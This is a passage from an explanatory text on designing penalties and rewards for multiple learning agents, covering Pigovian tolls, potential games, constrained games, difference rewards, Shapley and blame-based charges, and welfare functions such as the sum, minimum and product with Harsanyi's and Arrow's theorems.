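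These figures describe the worst case, which may be far from typical. Paccagnan and colleagues cite earlier work in which marginal-cost tolls became optimal again as the number of users grew on a fixed network, whereas their own worst case allows the network to change with the number of users. They also found better tolls that need no more information, since the best toll set road by road uses only that road's cost function. For costs that grow in proportion to traffic, its guarantee of 2.012 is almost as good as the 2 that earlier researchers obtained with tolls based on the whole network.

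The charge of 9 works in the credits example, even though the ten agents there are also large users, because each overuse does the same harm no matter how many other agents overuse. Restraint is therefore each agent's best choice whatever the others do, so there is no second equilibrium.

### Which equilibrium the agents reach

Even without a penalty, a game can have both a good equilibrium and a bad one. In a Stag Hunt, two players each earn 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria because neither player gains by switching alone.

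A penalty on defection can help here even though mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Any penalty above 1 removes the equilibrium in which both players defect, because defecting against a defector then earns less than cooperating. A smaller penalty still lowers how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate. Without a penalty, a player should cooperate only if the other is more than 50% likely to do so. With a penalty of 0.5, that threshold falls to 25%.

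Agents that learn by trial and error adjust their policies from experience rather than calculating an equilibrium, and each one's experience depends on policies that the others are still adjusting. As Devlin and Kudenko (2011) describe in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, an agent then finds that the same action in the same state starts to have different results, though the environment's rules have not changed. Agents could instead learn the value of every combination of actions, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents, and each agent would have to reveal its actions.

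Whether Pigou's toll reduces travel time can depend on how quickly drivers respond to it. Suppose every driver chooses today's road by comparing yesterday's time plus toll on each road. On the first day everyone takes the second road, where time and toll add up to 2. On the next day they all take the slow road, which leaves the second road empty and free, and on the third day they all return. The average time is an hour every day, the same as without the toll. With the same toll, if only a random tenth of the drivers reconsider each day, the share on the second road falls from 1 to 0.53 in six days and then alternates between about 0.48 and 0.53. The average time then stays close to the best possible 0.75.

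Learning is easier to analyse in a potential game, where a single function of everyone's choices, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's reward whenever that agent alone changes its choice. Agents that take turns improving their own rewards therefore all increase the potential. In reward shaping, a potential is instead a function that scores states.

In the ten-agent game, if k agents overuse, each agent receives a shared reward of −k, plus 4 if it is one of the k. The function 3k is a potential, because an agent that switches to overusing raises both its own reward and the potential by 3. The agents therefore move towards k = 10, even though the group's total reward, −6k, falls as k rises. A penalty of λ for overusing changes the potential to (3 − λ)k, so the agents move towards k = 0 once λ exceeds 3.

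*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends checking for a potential before choosing a learning algorithm. It gives two conditions that cover most cases: all agents receive the same reward, or each receives a shared reward plus a term that depends only on the state and that agent's own action. A penalty on an agent's own action fits the second condition. Over many steps, this condition may not be enough, because one agent's actions can change the states in which another receives its private term. If a potential exists, agents that each follow the gradient of their own reward converge to a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

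Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, tested penalties on agents that learn independently. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and the other player loses 0.5. Each agent could also name an action to penalise. If the other agent had taken that action, it lost 2 units of reward to the agent that penalised it. In earlier designs, punishing reduced the punisher's own reward, so agents had a reason to leave it to others. Without penalties, some of the 100 runs ended in mutual defection. With them, the agents consistently settled on cooperation after about 500 of 4,000 steps.

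Even with the penalties in this experiment, steady cooperation is not an equilibrium of the single round. The agents could penalise cooperation as well as defection, and penalising cooperation earns 2 a round against a partner that always cooperates. If both agents penalise cooperation, either can escape the penalty by defecting. The agents also had no memory of earlier rounds with which to sustain cooperation. The experiment is evidence of how one kind of learner behaved under one training schedule, and a designer should be cautious about expecting the same from learners that search longer for a better response.

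### Limits that several agents share

A designer may set a limit on a total, such as the combined emissions of several machines. Each agent's permitted choices then depend on what the others choose. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies that respects the limit and in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy while still respecting the limit.

Suppose two agents each run a machine like the one in the earlier example, with a benefit of 10x − x²/2 and x units of harm, and that their combined harm must not exceed 8. Without the limit, each would run at 10. Once the total is 8, neither can increase its own level without breaking the limit, and neither gains by reducing it, so every division of the 8 units is an equilibrium. An equal split gives a combined benefit of 64. If one agent takes all 8, the combined benefit is 48, and the other agent cannot run its machine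 without breaking the limit.

Charging both agents the same penalty per unit selects one of these equilibria. If the penalty is λ, each agent chooses 10 − λ, so λ = 6 gives 4 each and a total of 8. The division of 8 and 0 would require different penalties, 2 for the first agent and at least 10 for the second. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) describes the common penalty as the choice of an extra, virtual player who gains from raising it when the others exceed the limit and from lowering it when they are under the limit. The paper assumes the game is strongly monotone, a condition on how the agents' incentives respond to all their choices together. This assumption makes the equilibrium with a common penalty unique and lets the paper prove how fast the agents approach it.

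A game with a shared limit may have no equilibrium. In *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025) trace the conditions for one to exist back to Gérard Debreu, who assumed in 1952 that each agent always has some permitted choice, whatever the others do. The two machines don't satisfy that assumption, because if one runs at 9, the total exceeds 8 even if the other shuts down. In 1965 J. B. Rosen dropped the assumption for limits that all agents share, but required the permitted combinations to form a convex set, meaning that any average of two permitted combinations is also permitted. The machines satisfy this condition.

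Under many limits on collisions, the average of two permitted choices may not be permitted. Suppose two robots enter a crossing with probabilities p and q, and the chance that both enter, pq, must not exceed 0.5. The pairs (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) both meet the limit, but their average, (0.75, 0.75), gives 0.5625 and breaks it. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that an equilibrium still exists if each agent's permitted set is well behaved when the other agents' choices are held fixed, and if the boundary of the overall permitted region meets a further condition.

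They also give a learning method for potential games. It adds a barrier to the objective, a penalty that grows without bound as the agents approach the limit, so agents that start within the limit stay within it. The method needs a permitted starting point, and finding one can be computationally intractable for limits of this kind. The proof also assumes that each agent knows exactly how a small change in its strategy would affect its reward and the quantity being limited.

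### Why a common multiplier can fail

For the two machines, an algorithm could find the common penalty multiplier with the same updates that work for a single agent. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) showed that this approach can fail when agents choose their actions independently. A Markov game moves from state to state as the agents act, and a constrained Markov game adds limits on expected costs. The paper's counterexample needs only one state.

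Two agents each choose action 1 or action 2 and receive the same reward. It is 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 if they differ. When both choose 2 they also incur a cost of 1, which one can think of as a collision, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.5. If the agents choose action 2 with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is

3 − p − q + 3pq

and the limit is pq ≤ 0.5. The best they can do is p = q ≈ 0.71, which earns about 3.09.

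If a penalty of λ per collision replaces the limit, the 3pq term becomes (3 − λ)pq, and the best joint choice is always at a corner. Both agents always choose action 2 and collide when λ is below 1, and always choose action 1 and earn 3 when it is above 1. At λ = 1 the two corners tie, and an algorithm that searches for the right multiplier may return either. No penalty weight makes the mixture with p = q ≈ 0.71 the best choice.

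The single agent in the three-policy example could get around the same difficulty by mixing the two extremes over time. Here, the two agents could use a fair coin that both can see to choose action 2 together half the time and action 1 together the other half. They would earn 3.5 on average, with a collision chance of exactly 0.5. Agents that randomise separately cannot do this, because they often choose different actions. The multiplier method implicitly solves the problem for a pair that can coordinate, and that coordination is worth the difference between 3.5 and 3.09. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026), which represents shared limits by one common multiplier, assumes that there is no such difference.

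A traffic light works like a coin toss that both agents can see. A multiplier could serve the same purpose if both agents observe it, it keeps changing after training, and both respond to it at once. The limit would then hold on average over time, but the agents would still collide whenever the multiplier was low.

The penalty has even less effect when each agent responds to the other's choices. Suppose both agents have learned to choose action 2. If one switches alone to action 1, its reward changes from 4 − λ to 2, so it gains by switching only if λ exceeds 2. When λ is between 1 and 2, a planner who chose for both agents would avoid every collision, but two independent learners could keep colliding every time.

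Alatur and colleagues found the same failure in a simulated task. Two agents had to cross a 16-square grid within six moves while keeping the expected number of collisions to at most 0.1. One solution to the multiplier problem made them collide once on every run. In the team's own method, the agents take turns solving their own constrained problems, and each keeps its policy fixed during the other's turn. Each turn raises the potential by at least a minimum amount, so the process must end, and it ends close to a Nash equilibrium. With this method, the agents in the grid task learned to collide with a probability of 0.1.

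Taking turns requires coordination, and the agents need a starting policy that already meets the limit. In *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024), the agents instead work on a series of smaller problems, each of which keeps the new policy near the current one and within the limit. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers obtained good experimental results with multipliers in cooperative games. Their counterexample shows that a designer cannot count on such results and must check the final policy against the limit even when the multiplier has converged.

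### Shaping rewards in a game

Bonuses of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leave a single agent's best policy unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko proved that with several agents, such bonuses also leave the Nash equilibria unchanged, whether one agent receives them or all do. When the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the bonuses add the same amount to the value of each of its policies. Its best responses therefore stay the same, and so do the equilibria.

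*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves a converse, that any bonus of another form changes the equilibria of at least one game. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) addressed the case where Φ changes during learning, which the earlier proofs had excluded. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such changes also preserve the equilibria, whether they come from human feedback or from the agent's own estimates.

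The bonuses can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed that, for common learning methods, adding them is equivalent to starting the agent with higher value estimates for states where Φ is high. This changes how the agent explores and what the other agents experience, so the group may reach a different equilibrium. In a Stag Hunt with many moves, a potential that rises as each hunter approaches the stag could make the good equilibrium more likely. In the credits example, a potential could not help, because universal overuse is the only equilibrium.

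The protection holds only if Φ is a function of the state alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes a contrasting case, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent receives the sum of both rewards. As with the ten agents, sharing rewards this way removes the dilemma. It creates a new game with a new equilibrium. A designer facing a social dilemma wants that change, but a state-based bonus cannot produce it.

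## How to set the penalty for each agent

To penalize each agent for its own part in a joint result, a designer has to work out what that part was. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it also arises in teams of language models. Giving every agent the full team reward avoids the calculation, but that reward is hard to learn from in a large group. A tax on harm, such as Pigou's, requires an estimate of what would have happened if one agent had acted differently.

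### The difference reward

The difference reward compares the actual outcome with one that lacks a single agent's contribution:

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i)

Here z stands for what all the agents do, and G is the collective objective, written W earlier. The second term is the counterfactual. *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2018) explains that designers usually calculate it by removing the agent or giving it a default action.

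In the ten-agent example, G is −6k when k agents overuse the pool. With restraint as the default action, an agent that overuses receives

D_i = −6k − (−6(k − 1)) = −6

and an agent that holds back receives 0. The −6 is the agent's private gain of 3 minus the 9 it imposes on the others, so a charge of 9 on top of its ordinary reward creates the same incentive.

Removing the agent altogether gives different numbers. Among nine agents, each overuse loses the group 5 instead of 6, so D_i is −k − 5 for an overuser and −k for a restrained agent. If five others overuse, an agent gets −11 for overusing and −5 for restraint, so overusing still lowers its reward by 6. Tumer and Agogino report that a default close to the agent's average behaviour usually makes learning easier than removal does. With half an overuse as the default, the agent gets −3 for overusing and 3 for restraint. The designer should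 fix this average in advance, because an average of the agent's current behaviour shifts when the new reward changes that behaviour.

### Two requirements for a reward

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, set two requirements for an agent's reward. First, the reward must be factored, meaning that any change that raises it while the other agents' behaviour is held fixed also raises the collective objective. Second, it must be learnable, meaning that the agent can detect its own effect on its reward. They measure learnability by how strongly the reward depends on the agent's own action compared with the other agents' actions.

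Suppose each of the other nine agents overuses the pool half the time, at random. One agent then faces the following signals.

| Reward the agent receives | Change if it overuses | Standard deviation caused by the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | +3 | 1.5 |
| Team reward | −6 | 9 |
| Difference reward, with restraint as the default | −6 | 0 |

An agent can learn easily from its own reward, but that reward favours overuse. The team reward favours restraint but is harder to learn from, because the other agents cause more of its variation than the agent does.

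In some problems, no reward can fully meet both requirements. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of a collective objective equal to x·y, where one agent chooses x and another chooses y. Raising x increases the objective if y is positive and decreases it if y is negative, so a reward that depends only on x must sometimes favor a change that lowers the objective.

The difference reward is factored because the term it subtracts doesn't depend on the agent's action. When agent i alone changes its action, D_i and G change by the same amount. G is therefore a potential for the game, so when agents take turns improving their difference rewards, each improvement raises G. They may still stop before reaching the best outcome, as the two drivers did when a marginal-cost toll kept them on their detours.

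### The bar experiment

Wolpert and Tumer tested the difference reward on a version of economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem. In their simulation, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night with y visitors added y·e^(−y/6) to the collective objective, an amount that is highest at six visitors. An even spread of 24 agents a night gives a weekly total of about 3.1. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh, for a total of about 13.2.

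Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for each night and updated it after every visit. It tended to choose nights with high estimates, and its choices became less random over time. Wolpert and Tumer compared three rewards, each over 50 runs:

- an equal share of the value of the night the agent attended
- the team reward, which was the total for all seven nights
- the difference reward, with staying at home as the default

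Agents reached the best total with either the difference reward or the team reward, but the team reward took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. In a second version, where only one night counted, the team reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference reward. With equal shares, the total was poor and fell further as the agents learned.

Equal shares always add up to the collective objective, but they lead the agents away from its maximum. At the best arrangement, an agent on the crowded night receives almost nothing. If it moves to a night with six visitors, its share is about 0.31, so it moves, and many others do the same. Its arrival lowers that night's value from 2.21 to 2.18, so the difference reward for the move is about −0.03, compared with almost exactly zero for staying in the crowd.

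The difference reward also needs less information here. An agent only has to know the attendance on its own night, whereas the team reward depends on attendance on all seven nights. The team reward worked well with few agents but deteriorated as their number grew. The setting did favour the difference reward, because the agents influenced one another only through their rewards. Tumer and Agogino found a similar advantage with simulated rovers, which had to plan a sequence of moves. Rewards based on differences clearly outperformed both the team reward and rewards for each rover's own tokens.

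### When harms interact

In the ten-agent example, each overuse does the same harm whatever the others do. Dividing responsibility is harder when the harm depends on a combination of actions, as when two robots block a corridor that either could use alone without trouble. Suppose two agents each gain 7 by acting, and others suffer a harm of 12 only if both act.

| Agents that act | Total gain | Harm | Collective objective | Shapley charge per acting agent | Difference charge per acting agent |
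|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides a total according to average contributions. The calculation treats the agents as acting one after another and penalizes each for the harm it adds. The first adds nothing and the second adds 12, so each agent's share, averaged over the two possible orders, is 6. This penalty deters neither agent, though the rule looks fair because the shares always add up to the harm. An agent that acts still gains 1 after the penalty when the other acts, and gains 7 when the other doesn't, so both act, for a total of 2.

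The difference charge is the actual harm minus the harm that would have occurred without the agent. If both agents act, each is charged 12. An agent therefore loses 5 by acting when the other does, so one acts and the other holds back. The total is then 7, and neither agent is charged. If both acted anyway, perhaps while still learning, the charges would add up to 24 for a harm of 12. If the agents had separate owners, the owners could reasonably object to being charged twice for the same harm.

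A designer can avoid the double charge by charging the agents unequally. If the second agent is charged the full 12 whenever both act and the first is charged nothing, the first acts, the second holds back, and the charges never exceed the harm. Equal difference charges, by contrast, don't determine which agent acts, and the agents may randomise. In one equilibrium, each acts with probability 7/12, and the average total is only about 4.1.

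Difference charges can also add up to less than the harm. If either agent alone is enough to cause the harm of 12 and the second adds nothing, each agent's difference charge is zero when both act. The charge is still correct for each agent's individual choice, because stopping either agent alone would lose a gain of 7 without reducing the harm.

Calculating Shapley shares exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the harm for every subset of agents. Ten agents have 1,024 subsets, and 100 agents have more than 10^30. Difference charges require only one counterfactual per agent.

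### Learning the charges with a tax planner

A designer who can't calculate good rewards may be able to have the agents learn them. In *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, Liu, Singh and colleagues let two agents each learn its own reward function, but judged them by the team's reward. In two simulated tasks, these pairs outperformed pairs that followed the team reward, even when the time spent learning rewards counted against them.

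Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, assign the task to a central tax planner, which is itself a reinforcement learning agent. The name stands for Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax. Training repeats four steps:

1. The planner observes the state of the whole environment and every agent's action. In the experiments it also sees every agent's reward.
2. It sets a tax rate θ_i and an allowance rate δ_i for each agent.
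3. Each agent receives r_i − θ_i r_i + δ_i(θ_1 r_1 + … + θ_N r_N), which is its reward minus its tax, plus a share of all the taxes.
4. Each agent adjusts its policy to raise this amount, while the planner adjusts its rates to raise the sum of all the agents' rewards.

Suppose one agent earns 1 by picking an apple and pays 60% tax, while another earns nothing by cleaning the river that keeps the apples growing. If the cleaner receives all the tax, the picker ends up with 0.4 and the cleaner with 0.6. A bank can hold unspent taxes for later, and an extra term in the planner's objective discourages the planner from collecting more or less than it pays out.

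Hua and colleagues tested LOPT in two games. One was Escape Room, where an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door that opens only while enough others pull a lever. Any other change of position gives a reward of -1, so no agent has a reason to go to the lever. In one version, one of two agents had to pull the lever; in another, two of three did. The best possible total rewards are 9 and 8, respectively. LOPT reached the optimum in both versions, with the agents escaping in a single step, while agents that learned only from their own rewards failed completely. LOPT's planner taxed the agent at the door and rewarded those at the lever.

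In the second game, Cleanup, which is the one with the apples and the river, LOPT came close to the best total with two agents and also learned on a larger map with five. In one five-agent episode, two agents harvested full-time, one cleaned full-time and two did both. The planner taxed the harvesters heavily and gave the cleaner a large allowance. Both games are small, and a planner that has to observe every agent needs more computation as the group grows. Hua and colleagues list a decentralised version that needs less computation as future work.

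The theory behind LOPT is weaker than these results. Hua and colleagues argue that a planner that maximises the total reward will approximate the ideal Pigovian tax, but their proof leaves out the agents' influence on one another. They define the ideal tax as the fall in the group's total when one agent departs from the best joint plan. (The printed formula adds this amount to the agent's reward, but the proof requires subtracting it.) Suppose, in the two-agent example, that the plan is for only the first agent to act. If the second acts too, the total falls from 7 to 2, so its tax is 5. It gains 7 by acting, so it acts anyway. The tax is too low because it equals the harm to others, 12, minus the agent's own gain of 7.

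The trained planner can avoid this mistake because it doesn't use the formula. It tries different rates and learns which ones raise the total. In Escape Room, however, its tax rates lie between 0 and 1, so it can't take more than an agent has just earned. A lone overuser in the ten-agent example earns 3 while the others together lose 9, so the planner would have to supply the remaining incentive by rewarding agents for restraint.

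LOPT does not need an explicit counterfactual, but it can learn to tax only harms that lower some agent's reward. If robots block a corridor that human workers need and this does not lower any robot's reward, the planner gets no training signal to tax them.

### Dividing a joint penalty by blame

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, address harms of this kind. Their warehouse robots do no damage individually, but several robots with large shelves can block a narrow corridor. The method, called RECON, has four steps:

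1. Each robot calculates the best policy for its own task and ignores side effects.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty for what the robots would do together. If the penalty is within a set tolerance, the process stops.
3. The monitor divides the penalty among the robots according to how much each could have reduced it.
4. Each robot recalculates its policy with its share of the penalty as a second objective, below its task.

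For the third step, let R be the joint penalty in the current situation, R* the highest penalty possible in any situation, and m_i the lowest penalty that robot i could have brought about alone. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, robot i's share is

B_i = R·b_i / (b_1 + … + b_N), where b_i = ½(R* + R − m_i)

To find m_i, the monitor varies only the features that robot i controls and that affect the harm, such as the size of its shelf. It considers only situations that the robots could reach.

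Suppose R and R* are both 12. Robot A could have reduced the penalty to zero by carrying a small shelf, and robot B couldn't have changed it. Then b is 12 for A and 6 for B, so A's share of the penalty is 8 and B's is 4. Because the shares always add up to the joint penalty, B is penalized for harm it couldn't have prevented. The most blameworthy robot's share is also at most twice a blameless robot's, because b is half of R* for a robot that couldn't have changed the penalty and never exceeds R* for any robot. With A and 99 robots like B, A's share of the 12 would be only 0.24, and each other robot's would be 0.12.

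In the two-agent example, RECON would give each agent a penalty of 6, the same as its Shapley share, and that wouldn't outweigh a gain of 7. But under RECON, a robot reduces its penalty only by choosing among actions within a set margin of the best for its task, rather than by weighing the penalty against the task. It will take a different corridor if that adds little or no time, but it won't abandon a delivery, however great the side effect.

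The penalties from the third step cover only the situations that arose under the original policies. When the robots change their behavior, they may cause side effects in situations the penalties don't cover. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore also trained a model to extend the penalties to unfamiliar situations. In some versions, they added the counterfactual situations to the training data.

They simulated underwater sampling, a kitchen and a warehouse, with half the robots recalculating their policies. RECON and its extended versions caused smaller side effects than the alternatives in all three. They then tested two real robots on a floor plan where some side effects were unavoidable. With the extended method, the robots encountered side-effect states 10.33% of the time, compared with 40.33% when they ignored side effects and 38.86% with a version of the difference reward.

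The last comparison provides little evidence about ordinary difference charges, because Rustagi and Saisubramanian's version compares the actual penalty with the highest one the robot could have caused. An ordinary difference charge compares it with the penalty if the robot were removed or given a harmless default. They also describe the trained model only as part of their own method, so the model may account for some of the gap.

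RECON requires a model of the side-effect penalty, which the designer can supply or learn from human feedback. The designer must also know which features cause the harm. If the monitor varied a robot's position in the corridor instead of the size of its shelf, it wouldn't measure how much the large shelf contributed.

### When the counterfactual is wrong

An error in estimating the harm matters only if it changes an agent's choice. In the ten-agent example, any charge between 3 and 11 gives the right result for both ordinary overuse and the urgent job worth 12. But on the day when overuse is worth 9, the charge must exceed 8, so a designer who estimates the harm at 7 instead of 9 would set the charge too low.

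To compute an agent's difference reward, the designer takes the record of what happened, replaces that agent's action and evaluates the collective objective G again. The designer doesn't need to model the whole system or predict how the other agents would have responded. But the reward gives the right incentive only if the designer also replaces everything that the action changed, and an error about which agents the action affects can reverse the incentive.

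Wolpert and Tumer constructed a case in which an incorrect counterfactual teaches an agent to make the wrong choice. Each leader chooses a night, and its two followers always attend on the same night as the leader. A group scores 1 if it attends on night 1 and 0 if it attends on night 0, so the leader should choose night 1. The leader's reward is the group's actual score minus its score in a counterfactual. A correct counterfactual moves all three agents to night 0, so the leader receives 1 − 0 = 1 for choosing night 1. If the designer overlooks the followers and moves only the leader, the counterfactual puts the leader on night 0 and the followers on night 1. This can never happen, but the scoring formula still assigns it a value. If that value is 2, the leader receives 1 − 2 = −1 for choosing night 1 and 0 for choosing night 0, so it learns to choose night 0.

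Wolpert and Tumer ran an experiment with scores designed to produce this failure, starting with random guesses about which agents each leader affected. The group's total started low and fell. After 500 weeks, a program found, for each agent, the two others whose attendance correlated most closely with its own and added them to that agent's counterfactual. The total quickly rose to the maximum. With randomly generated scores, they applied the correction after 2,000 weeks, and the total dipped before reaching its best value.

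Correlation is only a rough guide to influence, because agents that follow the same timetable also attend on the same nights. They could take the place of real followers on a list of two. A longer list would be safer, since Wolpert and Tumer prove that a counterfactual may include unaffected agents without misaligning the reward, but each added agent can make the reward harder to learn from. In the extreme case, the counterfactual replaces every agent's action and subtracts the same constant from every outcome, which leaves the agent with the team reward.

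## How to combine many agents' interests into one objective

The difference reward, the Shapley share and Pigou's tax all start from a collective objective that someone has already chosen. Whoever chooses it decides whose interests count and how to weigh one agent's gain against another's loss.

The easiest way to ignore an interest is to leave it out of the formula, as happened with the human workers whose corridor the robots blocked. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from everyone an AI system will affect. It notes that some of them, such as small children and animals, can't easily state their preferences and might need dedicated representatives.

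### The sum, the minimum and the product

A welfare function turns the payoffs of everyone on the list into one number. The three most common are the sum, the minimum and the product. Economists call the product Nash welfare, after John Nash, whose 1950 solution to the bargaining problem maximises the product of the parties' gains. Suppose three agents face three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
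|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 1 | 22 | 1 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 125 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 4 | 18 | 4 | 180 |

The sum picks A, the minimum picks B and the product picks C, although all three functions use the same nine payoffs.

The sum counts every unit the same, whoever receives it. It also suits learning algorithms, which can add up rewards across agents and time steps in any order. If the agents can pass gains to one another, the largest total is the best starting point. They could divide the 22 units of outcome A as 8, 7 and 7, which gives each of them more than B does. Without transfers, A leaves two of the three agents with 1 unit each.

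Using the minimum as the objective protects the worst-off agent, which makes sense where falling below some level does serious damage. But the minimum doesn't reflect how well everyone else does, so it ranks (5, 5, 5) above (100, 100, 4). If one agent gets 1 whatever happens, helping the others beyond 1 doesn't raise the minimum. A common fix is to break ties by comparing the second-worst-off agents, then the third.

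Maximising the product of the agents' payoffs is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, so proportional changes matter. Moving from B to C raises agent 1's payoff by 80% and lowers agent 3's by 20%, so the product rises by 44% (1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44). The product is a compromise between the total and its distribution, but it fails when payoffs can be zero or negative. In the ten-agent example, universal restraint gives everyone 0, for a product of 0, while universal overuse gives everyone −6, for a product of about 60 million. The product therefore favours overuse, which leaves every agent worse off. The designer has to measure gains from a baseline instead. Bargaining theory uses what each party would get without an agreement. If that is −6, restraint gives each agent a gain of 6 and overuse gives none.

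### Comparing one agent's units with another's

Suppose someone records agent 2's payoffs in units a tenth of the size, which multiplies them by ten. The sums become 31 for A, 60 for B and 63 for C, so C now has the largest sum, even though only the units have changed. All three products grow tenfold, so C still has the largest product.

Economists call this problem the interpersonal comparison of utility. To use the sum, a designer must know how a unit for one agent compares with a unit for another. To use the minimum, the designer must compare the agents' levels to establish who is worst off. The minimum still picks B after agent 2's units change, but dividing agent 1's payoffs by ten makes the minimums 1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the choice switches to A. The product requires neither comparison, but it does need a meaningful zero for each agent. Adding 10 to every payoff of agents 2 and 3 makes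 the products 2,420, 1,125 and 1,890, so the product picks A, while the sum's choice stays the same.

A welfare function that ignores units can also ignore real differences in what is at stake. Suppose agent A can finish 2 jobs and agent B 1, or A can finish 1 and B 2. Each of A's jobs serves one person, and each of B's serves ten. Counted in people served, the outcomes are (2, 10) and (1, 20). The sum is higher for the second outcome, at 21 compared with 12, but the product is 20 for both.

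When one designer writes all the rewards, scaling an agent's reward is the same as weighting it, and it's better to choose that weight deliberately than to let a careless choice of units set it. When the agents have separate owners, the designer may have to rely on the payoffs they report. If the objective adds these payoffs, an owner who reports every payoff as ten times larger gets ten times the weight. Multiplying the payoffs instead removes this advantage, but an owner can still gain by exaggerating how well it would do without an agreement.

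### Harsanyi's case for adding

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for a weighted sum. His aggregation theorem concerns lotteries, meaning options whose outcome depends on chance, and it makes three assumptions:

- Each individual ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The collective ranking also follows expected utility.
- If all individuals prefer one lottery to another, or all are indifferent between them, the collective ranking agrees.

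These assumptions imply that collective utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. The third assumption makes the collective value depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. The second makes the value of a coin toss between two outcomes equal to the average of their values. A function that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

Using the minimum of the agents' payoffs as the objective can conflict with either the agents' shared preferences or expected utility. Suppose two agents can have (10, 0), (0, 10) or (1, 1). Both prefer a coin toss between the first two, worth 5 to each on average, to a certain 1. If the designer takes the minimum of each outcome and then averages, the toss scores 0 and (1, 1) scores 1, even though both agents prefer the toss. If the designer averages each agent's payoff first, the toss scores 5 although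 both of its possible results score 0, and expected utility doesn't allow a lottery to be better than all of its outcomes. The product of the payoffs has the same problem. The order also affects what agents learn in training, because an objective based on the minimum in each episode favours (1, 1), while one based on long-run averages lets the agents take turns at 10.

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights or show that they should be equal. Multiplying an agent's utility by ten and dividing its weight by ten gives the same collective ranking, so the problem of comparing utilities between agents remains. The theorem also does not show that the utilities measure well-being, since they only have to describe preferences over lotteries. The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second assumption in 1967. If one credit could go to either of two agents with equal claims, an equally weighted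 sum rates tossing a coin for it no higher than giving it to the first agent, though many people would say the coin toss is fairer.

### Arrow's theorem and its limits

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 starts from less information, because each individual supplies only a ranking. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, Arrow asked for a method that meets four conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
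- It produces a complete and transitive collective ranking, so that if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z.
- It ranks one option above another whenever every individual does.
- Its ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

When there are at least three options and a finite number of individuals, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions, in which one individual's preferences prevail whatever the others want. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual lesson is to relax the last condition. Many voting rules do this, and they can produce different results. In their example, with the options relabelled, 23 voters rank X, Y and Z.

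| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

The Borda count gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, so Z wins with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is Z, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. The ranked-pairs rule uses the majorities between pairs of options, which form a cycle here because X beats Y by 1 vote, Y beats Z by 3 and Z beats X by 7. It drops the narrowest majority, X over Y, and ranks Y first.

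The Borda result violates Arrow's last condition. Of the 23 voters, 13 prefer Y to Z, so Y would win if those were the only options. Z ranks above Y only because of how voters rank X.

The theorem applies only to methods that use rankings alone, so it doesn't show that every collective choice is arbitrary or dictatorial. Rankings omit how strongly each agent prefers one outcome to another. If outcome A in the earlier table gave agent 1 a payoff of 10 instead of 20, every agent would still rank the three outcomes in the same order, but A's total would fall to 12 and C would have the highest total. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even when the strength of each individual's preferences is known, if those strengths can't be compared between individuals. The sum and the minimum avoid it by making such comparisons, and the product avoids it by relying on a meaningful zero.

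### Agents trained on the group's total

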